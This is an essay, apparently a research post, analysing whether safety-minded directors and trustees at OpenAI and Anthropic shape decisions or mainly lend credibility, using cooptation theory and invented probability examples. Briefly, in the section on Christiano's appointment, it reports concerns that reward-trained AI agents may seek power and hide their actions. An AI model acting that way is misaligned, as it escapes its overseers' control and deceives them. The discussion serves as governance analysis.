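Most of these mechanisms don't require bad faith. A sincere scientist can vouch for a company, attract recruits and gradually adopt its outlook without anyone planning it. According to Ochigame, Ito believed that Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership on AI's founding co-chair, had meant it to be much more than "white washing" and that it had simply taken the usual course. Bietti argued that even ethics work done in good faith, with some good results, could mislead the public into accepting policies it had previously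 contested. Influencing regulation and keeping people silent depend more on deliberate choices, since someone has to cite the oversight body to legislators or draft the agreement that stops people talking, though the executive who cites the body may believe in it.

Derek Shiller, who also joined the discussion of Remmelt's post, asked whether it would be better if nobody at the leading companies worked on safety. Remmelt would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems were for and who could use them, as engineers do in other industries. But if the jobs were close to ceremonial, Remmelt would rather the companies left them unfilled and admitted that they were scaling recklessly, though Remmelt accepted that the companies would not do this. Cotton-Barratt thought it would take much stronger arguments to show that companies should invest less in safety.

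If all the safety-minded people left a company together, it would lose their technical work, some of its appeal to recruits and perhaps the trust of regulators. The argument that insiders provide cover implies that this loss would be substantial, because people the company could lose without harm could not have been protecting it. But people that valuable also have bargaining power if they can credibly threaten to leave together, and the more cover they provide, the more they could demand for staying.

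People who leave separately have much less bargaining power than people who leave together, because the company can replace them one at a time. Raemon counted two waves of alignment researchers leaving OpenAI by July 2024, and the company kept building and releasing models. This is only weak evidence about what a joint departure would do, because the non-disparagement agreements probably hid some of the reasons for the first wave and other safety researchers stayed.

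## The view that it depends on the insider's powers

Both sides so far have mostly argued about safety-minded insiders as a group. A third position holds that the same person can change decisions in one role and serve only for show in another, because the roles carry different powers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or his delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An expert on the advisory group who considers a model too dangerous could only advise against releasing it, but the same expert on the Safety and Security Committee could vote to halt the release.

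### Cooptation in the Tennessee Valley

This position owes much to the sociologist Philip Selznick. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency was new and had powerful organizations around it, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions. Selznick called what followed cooptation, which he defined as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*).

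Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation. In formal cooptation, an organisation that needs legitimacy, or an orderly way to reach the public, gives outsiders visible positions. For example, local farmers' associations helped to run the agency's fertiliser trials. The farmers took on some of the work and responsibility but gained little control over policy. In informal cooptation, an organisation gives way to people who could obstruct it, often without announcing it. The agency needed the cooperation of the state agricultural colleges and their allied farm organisations. Supporters of these groups inside the agency gained enough control to change its policies, including its plan to keep land around the new reservoirs in public ownership.

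The people with the official positions therefore had less power than the people whose support the agency could not do without. In *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, O'Toole and Meier (2004) analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found a similar pattern. They concluded that an organisation's partners can bias its actions towards its better-off clients. If AI companies behave the same way, they will concede more readily to investors, suppliers and large customers than to a respected researcher who brings nothing the company needs.

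Later writers often use "cooptation" only for cases where critics gain no power. Green applied it to institutions that adopt parts of their critics' case, and often win the critics' support, without giving them authority to decide anything. But power can also be partial. The policy analyst Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation" has eight levels, from manipulation through consultation to control by citizens. *Who represents me?*, a study of patients on health care advisory councils, compared its findings with the ladder. A minority of the patients worried that their councils were "window dressing", but the participants did not seem to expect full control. Advisers can be content with little power, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of influence.

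### Five conditions

Selznick's study and the disputes about AI companies suggest five conditions that help an insider win an argument against an executive: authority over the decision, access to information that executives cannot block, protection from removal, willingness to leave, and an ally outside the company. These conditions matter much less for measures that nobody opposes, which a skilled engineer may be able to introduce without any of them.

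An insider has authority over a decision if the company cannot go ahead without their agreement. Being responsible for a piece of work is not enough. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which according to Green had four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger was responsible for developing "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, but industry representatives removed them from the final guidelines. An insider's formal authority can also be unclear. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

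Even a veto is of little use to an insider who learns about a problem after the launch. Green noted that executives can prevent engineers from understanding the full scope of their work, which also limits dissent. A right to receive board papers only partly solves this, because the executives' own staff usually write them. Insiders are in a stronger position if they can question the people who ran the tests, or have their own staff.

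An insider who is protected from removal can lose one argument and still be there for the next. According to Green, engineers who protest against a project often resign or are replaced while the company carries on. Legal protection may not be enough to keep an insider in place. Shareholders could not vote out the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, yet most of those directors left the board when he returned. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it is for directors to use their powers against the wishes of staff and investors than of how OpenAI treats safety objections.

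Executives have more reason to listen to complaints from valuable people who might leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit". Someone who would never resign can still vote against management, but gives outsiders no warning when the company stops listening.

The farm leaders in the Tennessee Valley were powerful because they had supporters outside the agency. Green credited the most notable improvements in the use and regulation of technology to activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars acting together. The California Attorney General is a potential ally of OpenAI's committee, because the company's memorandum with that office includes the committee's veto. An ally does not have to share the insider's views about AI risk if it has a reason to act when the company breaks a promise.

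Some of these conditions are of little use without each other. For example, an insider with authority can do little without information. Other conditions can partly substitute for each other. An employee whom the company can dismiss at any time may still have some bargaining power if a competitor would readily hire them.

Insiders who meet all five conditions may still choose not to act. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, which reduces that temptation. Frazier called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped choose the first ones. This is a serious problem for judging insiders by their powers, because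 a company may give a veto only to people it expects to use it sparingly. If a veto goes unused, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the launches were safe or the company chose its overseers for their restraint.

### What an insider's presence tells outsiders

Willingness to leave also determines how much outsiders can learn from the fact that an insider is still at a company. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is careful about safety. The insider would stay with probability 0.9 if the company is careful, and with probability *s* if it is careless. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the company is careful, given that the insider has stayed:

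(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *s*)

If *s* is 0.7, the insider would probably stay at a careless company too. Out of 100 companies, 40 are careful and the insider stays at 36 of them. The other 60 are careless and the insider stays at 42. The insider therefore stays at 78 companies, 36 of which are careful. Seeing the insider stay raises the outsider's estimate that a company is careful only slightly, from 40% to about 46%.

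If *s* is 0.2, the insider stays at only 12 of the 60 careless companies, so 36 of the 48 companies with the insider, or 75%, are careful. The two insiders could have the same job and reputation, but only the second one's presence is informative, because that insider would probably have left a careless company. The second insider leaves 4 careful companies and 48 careless ones, so a resignation should cut the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is careful to about 8%.

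The same numbers can also measure the cover an insider gives a company. An outsider who wrongly believes that the insider would quit a careless company will put the chance that this company is careful at 75%, when the insider's presence justifies only 46%. The company gains 29 percentage points of unearned trust.

This conflicts with Shlegeris's advice to stay at careless companies. People who follow that advice may be right to do so, but their presence should give outsiders almost no reassurance. If they deliberately sought out careless companies, their presence would even be a bad sign. Judging developers by their results, as Christiano asked, avoids this problem.

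### Weighing influence against lost regulation

An insider's net effect depends on how much harm the unearned trust does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insider takes part in ten decisions, has a 0.1 chance of improving each one, and adds 0.2 units of safety with each improvement. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 units.

Suppose also that legislators are considering a rule for AI companies that would be worth 8 units, and that they would have a 30% chance of passing it if the insider stayed away. If the insider's presence reassures them enough to lower the chance to 28%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 units, and the insider does slightly more good than harm. If the chance falls to 27%, the expected loss is 0.24 units, and the insider does more harm than good. The good and harm are equal at 27.5%.

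The result depends on the insider's powers. A veto that doubled the chance of improving each decision would raise the benefit to 0.4 units, and the insider would then do net harm only if the rule's chances fell by more than five percentage points. The benefit would be only 0.1 units if executives hid half of the decisions, and 0.06 if they dismissed the insider after three. An insider with an outside ally could raise the rule's chances instead of lowering them, which would add to the benefit. Giving legislators evidence, for instance, might raise them to 31%.

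Stronger powers can also give a company more cover, since a committee with a veto will probably reassure legislators more than an adviser would. The danger is greatest when the veto looks strong but doesn't work. The example also treats all ten decisions as equally important. A company might give way on nine small matters and refuse on the one that carries most of the risk, and then counting the insider's victories would be very misleading.

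### Which quantities the evidence can estimate

If companies released minutes, researchers could count the decisions that insiders took part in. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays provides a small amount of this information. But companies publish little, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this makes it really hard to know how well a company is governed.

The chance that an insider changes a decision is harder to estimate, because nobody sees what the company would have done otherwise. There are too few leading AI companies for a good statistical comparison. Other industries have enough firms to compare those with and without a particular kind of director or risk officer, though the results may not carry over to AI. To estimate the probability that an insider stays, researchers can record who left which company and when. They would then need to classify the companies as careful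 or careless without relying on who had left.

Surveys and experiments can measure how much a well-known name raises people's trust in a company, but not how much that trust changes the chance that a law passes. In the example, one percentage point was enough to turn a net benefit into net harm, and no study could detect so small an effect on a single bill. There is also no record from which to calculate the value of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The evidence can therefore help show which roles give insiders more influence, but not whether a particular insider does more good than harm.

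### What each condition predicts

The view that it depends on the insider's powers would explain nothing if its supporters could account for any outcome afterwards by naming a power the insider had or lacked. They can avoid this by stating in advance what they expect to find and what would count against the view.

| Condition | Expected finding | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
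| Authority over the decision | Companies change contested launches more often when insiders can block them than when insiders only advise | Advisers and holders of a veto get the same results |
| Information executives cannot withhold | Insiders with their own access to test results raise problems before launch, while those who rely on summaries often find out afterwards | Both groups raise the same problems equally early |
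| Protection from removal | Protected insiders object more often, and go on objecting after a defeat | Protected insiders are just as quiet as unprotected ones |
| Willingness to leave | Executives concede more to valuable staff who could easily work elsewhere | Staff who cannot afford to leave win just as much |
| An ally outside the company | Objections succeed more often when a regulator, journalist or organised group of staff can take them up | Purely private objections succeed just as often |

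Some of these findings would also help decide between the other two positions. If insiders mainly change decisions through expertise and persuasion, advisers without any of the five advantages should still win some contested arguments. If insiders mainly provide cover, even a well-informed committee with a veto and members whose positions are secure should give way when a launch is worth enough money. The most useful cases are therefore launches that the company badly wanted and an insider had the power to stop.

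## Safety-minded directors at OpenAI, 2017 to 2026

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have sat on OpenAI's board for most of its history, and in 2023 some of them helped dismiss the chief executive. The company's record is therefore a good test of whether directors can use formal power against the wishes of executives, staff and investors.

### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder, recommended granting OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, more analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic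 research.

The two organisations were already close. Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before publication. These ties probably made OpenAI more willing to listen to Karnofsky, but they gave outsiders less reason to treat Open Philanthropy as an independent judge of OpenAI.

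Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The public evidence is thin. In an online discussion years later, a participant who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The participant added that influence on a board is hard to prove. Another participant recalled hearing that the board seat had led to positive changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret.

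In the best-documented episode, Karnofsky objected that OpenAI's plan for a for-profit arm undervalued the nonprofit, but the plan went ahead. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in a 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *OpenAI #16* and found mostly fair. According to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against the plan. The minutes record him as abstaining, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt an investigation. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

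Critics soon argued that OpenAI had gained more from the seat than Open Philanthropy had. Hoffman (2017) reasoned in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In another online discussion, the later charge was that the endorsement brought OpenAI recruits and discouraged an influential community from denouncing it.

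This is partly plausible, since safety researchers did join OpenAI in these years and many said little against it in public. But OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements could also explain the silence of those who left. The claim that Altman planned the exchange is weaker, since he was only co-chair of the board in 2017 and became chief executive two years later. It is also unclear what would have happened without the grant. The participant who had spoken to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would simply have raised its next funding round sooner, while others thought the grant might have sped up OpenAI's research.

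### How the board dismissed Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

OpenAI's board had always had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but Sutskever needed a majority to use it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

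The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo through a link that would disappear. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision moments before the announcement.

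The directors met the executives soon afterwards. Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately.

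Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any employees who left with him. About 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back. Sutskever and Murati both signed it, although Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also voted to reinstate Altman and expressed regret for his part in the dismissal, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

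Altman returned as chief executive less than five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him.

### What the directors objected to

Toner later gave her reasons in a podcast interview. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. After she published a paper that criticised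 OpenAI, she said, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

The ChatGPT example is the best known, but it may not be the strongest. OpenAI staff thought of the launch as a minor research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months, so Altman may not have realised that it was worth reporting to the board.

The examples about safety reviews are more serious. Farrow and Marantz reported that in December 2022 Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning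 it.

Several of the people involved testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati described Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

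Taylor, who now chairs both of OpenAI's boards, contradicted them. In WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he called Altman "forthright with me and the other board members". The court never settled the matter. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. Many witnesses also had something at stake. Sutskever held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so criticizing Altman could have cost him money, which makes his criticism more credible.

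The dismissal was therefore mainly about honesty, but it also concerned safety, since the directors depended on Altman for accurate information about safety reviews.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. The directors reversed their decision because they expected most of the company to leave, not because a court or shareholder overruled them. They could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff stay or control where Microsoft spent its money.

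Money partly explains why the staff sided with Altman. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, a deal that lets employees sell their shares, and the lead investor put it on hold after the dismissal. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025), a former employee who had signed the letter says that people had millions of dollars at stake, and that many did not really trust Altman but thought the company would die if they didn't sign. OpenAI's lawyers have called the claim that staff acted only for money outrageous. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an employee could want both to protect their savings and to save the company.

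The directors' information was also weaker than it looked. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that if this happened, no board should accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever had relied on Murati's account, and he testified in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not thought to speak to several of the people his memo named, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

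The directors had also persuaded almost nobody outside the boardroom. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear explanation of Altman's lack of candour, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Nadella and his colleagues then discussed 14 possible directors for the board that would take over if Altman returned, and vetoed at least two. Nadella described this as making suggestions. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, thus had a say in who would oversee Altman, although it had no vote on the board.

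In his testimony, Sutskever blamed the failure to remove Altman on haste, inexperience and poor legal advice, which suggests that a better-prepared board might have succeeded. Such a board could have checked the evidence, given the staff specific reasons and had a permanent successor ready. But preparation would have been risky, because the more people the directors told, the more likely Altman was to find out. Sutskever believed Altman would then have stopped them. Planning in secret protects a board's majority, but it also keeps the board from building support among the staff and investors it will need afterwards.

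Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The failed dismissal thus left safety-minded insiders with less power than before. The board did not appoint another specialist in AI safety until Zico Kolter joined in 2024.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The power to delay a launch is much easier for directors to use than the power to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which began as an advisory body in May 2024, gained the power to delay launches that September. After a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight committee of the board, and Altman was no longer a member. According to Peters, in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, company leaders would brief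 the committee on safety tests for major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher among the four.

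The committee's powers became harder for OpenAI to withdraw in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it to restructure. Delaware is where OpenAI is incorporated, and California is where it has its headquarters. The conditions covered the committee's power to halt releases, its chair's access to the company's board meetings and papers, and the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. They also included the following:

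- The committee can require safety measures across OpenAI, and not only delay or halt releases.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to these arrangements.

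Some of these conditions address weaknesses of the 2023 board. The chair no longer has to rely on what the chief executive chooses to mention, and the attorneys general now have a formal reason to take an interest if OpenAI weakens the committee. The rule about shareholders gives directors who put safety first an explicit duty to point to. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form of OpenAI's company, normally have to balance the public benefit against investors' interests. Before the deal, Lovely noted that no court had ever held such a corporation in Delaware liable for failing to pursue its mission.

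The committee is still less independent than these conditions might make it seem. When Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. One former employee told Lovely in 2025 that a large majority of directors were loyal to Altman and could not act as a check on him. That may be unfair to D'Angelo, but the worry is reasonable because the committee belongs to the same board. Advance notice lets an attorney general object to a change but doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it.

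### The committee's record

Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay is the best public evidence that it has used its power. Executives might have held the models back anyway. He said nobody pushed back, which could mean that OpenAI respects the committee or that the delays did the company little harm. The requests show that directors can slow a launch, but not that they can do so when the company badly wants to go ahead.

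OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice in August 2026, when it slowed work on a model called Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the plan. The committee's part in the decision is not public, nor is its part in the decision the following month to withhold a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have insisted on these decisions, or the executives may have reached the same view without it.

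The power to halt releases also doesn't cover what happens before a release. A participant in the online discussion of Christiano's appointment pointed out that most of the risk of losing control of an AI system comes from training it and using it inside the company. Blocking a launch would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. The committee's other powers might cover training and internal use, but it is uncertain how far they reach.

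### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation added Christiano to the committee as its second specialist in AI safety. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

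The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a legal deadline. The Foundation had until late October to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and before the appointment Kolter was the only one. Since the Foundation had to fill such a seat, the appointment alone is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted more oversight. The conditions did not require a prominent critic, though, so choosing one is stronger evidence. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

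Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he gave these numbers to communicate his beliefs and had not derived them from a precise model. He thought AI companies might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, and that progress could then become extremely fast. He also worried that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions.

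He thought that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, but that an AI developer could do a great deal alone by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it rose to the occasion, though he said he was not endorsing its safety practices.

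Christiano's appointment means the US government loses some of his expertise on the same subject OpenAI's committee wanted it for. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of OpenAI's competitors. Whether the appointment is worth this loss depends on how much the committee lets him change.

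### Objections and replies

The harshest criticism came from other people who work on AI safety. One of them, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued in the discussion of Christiano's statement that AI companies had largely captured the field. This critic said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. The critic saw Christiano's decision as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and also resigned from Constellation, a research centre where Christiano's views have been influential.

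Another participant thought it was unethical to do technical work for OpenAI but considered a seat on the committee defensible, because they trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the oversight was not real. Someone then pointed out that Christiano had presumably signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never said so publicly. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and explained at length why he had not disclosed it. He added that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none. The participant who had raised the issue of trust found the explanation reasonable.

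His earlier silence still matters, because his staying on is weaker evidence that the committee works if he is unlikely to resign publicly over a serious failure.

Readers also disagreed about whether being a director had already softened his language. One replied that the statement was starker than his earlier writing, even if he would have put it more strongly as an outsider. His interview with Patel two months later supports that reply. There he gave an estimate closer to 10% than to 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean he had become more worried, because his earlier estimate of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. But he was at least still willing to give alarming estimates in public after joining the board.

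Other participants asked what the committee would do that it had not done before, and whether the Foundation could hire safety researchers who did not work for the company. Even after Christiano's appointment, the committee still depends on OpenAI's own staff for tests and reports. Hiring outside researchers would address that weakness.

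## Anthropic, where safety-minded people run the company

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman relied on others for information and could not win over the staff. At Anthropic, people who worry about catastrophic AI risk founded the company and run it. They set budgets, see test results and decide what to train. If Anthropic still behaves much like its rivals, the reason cannot be that these people lack power inside the company. Competition may leave even determined executives little room to act differently, or they may believe that staying at the frontier is the safest course.

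### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020, after a bitter dispute with its executives. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and said they wanted to put safety first.

They had influence at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and became vice-president of research. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, some colleagues wanted to build larger models gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. He argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because the lead would give researchers time to make them safe.

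That plan depended on controlling what OpenAI did with the models afterwards. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, and researchers at other companies began pressing their managers for similar projects. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision for a company was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

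The founders also believed a separate company could influence the whole industry. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that good safety research requires building the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. The company also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy each other's safety practices. A safety team inside OpenAI could not have done this alone. But the strategy works only if Anthropic keeps up with its rivals, which gives the company a reason to compete hard.

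### Who the trustees are

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that most of its directors would answer to people with no financial stake in the company. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search. Those five were Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board; Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; and the heads of three charitable organisations.

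The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the other three as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The four have experience running institutions and advising governments, but none made their name in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

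The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees own no shares that might sway them, but the prospect of a senior job at the company could. There is no public sign that it affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

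### The directors they chose

The trust's power comes from a single share with no financial value, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The number grew in stages, because Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. A LessWrong user, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pieced together who held each seat in early October 2026:

| Who elected the director | Director | Background |
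|---|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
| The trust | Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House |
| The trust | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| The trust | Vacant since May 2026 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, resigned after about two years |
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive |
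| Holders of common shares | Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

The vacancy left the board with six directors, three of them appointed by the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so while the seat was empty he would have won any vote that set the trust's appointees against the other three directors, unless he had a conflict of interest.

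The trust chose directors with long experience of running large organisations, none of whom specialises in AI safety. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan's background may be useful, because drug companies are used to testing products for years before they can sell them. But a committee without a technical expert depends heavily on staff to explain the evidence. A machine-learning researcher chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, which can halt releases. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to Anthropic's board.

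The trust's only publicly documented decisions are its choices of directors and trustees. No public record shows the trust, or the directors it elected, changing how Anthropic trained or released a model. They may have agreed with the founders, won arguments in private or rarely intervened. Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trust to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy. It expected trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by making sure executives had reason to test models carefully before racing to market.

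### What shareholders can override

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that the trust would keep its right to elect most of the board. A second special share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot hold a majority of those votes, however many shares they buy.

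The founders have to act together to use this power. If most of them cannot agree, their share follows the way the public votes. They lose their share once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so it could become more important as founders leave.

The trust's powers over other decisions are harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's own account mentioned only a right to advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company. As loops explained, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees could presumably respond through the directors they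 elect. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic denied in the filing that the trust had authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees therefore seem to have much more power over who governs Anthropic than over its daily decisions.

Shareholders can also change the trust itself. Its original design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of shareholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust became more powerful. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. When loops wrote in October, the trust agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check how large a majority was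 required.

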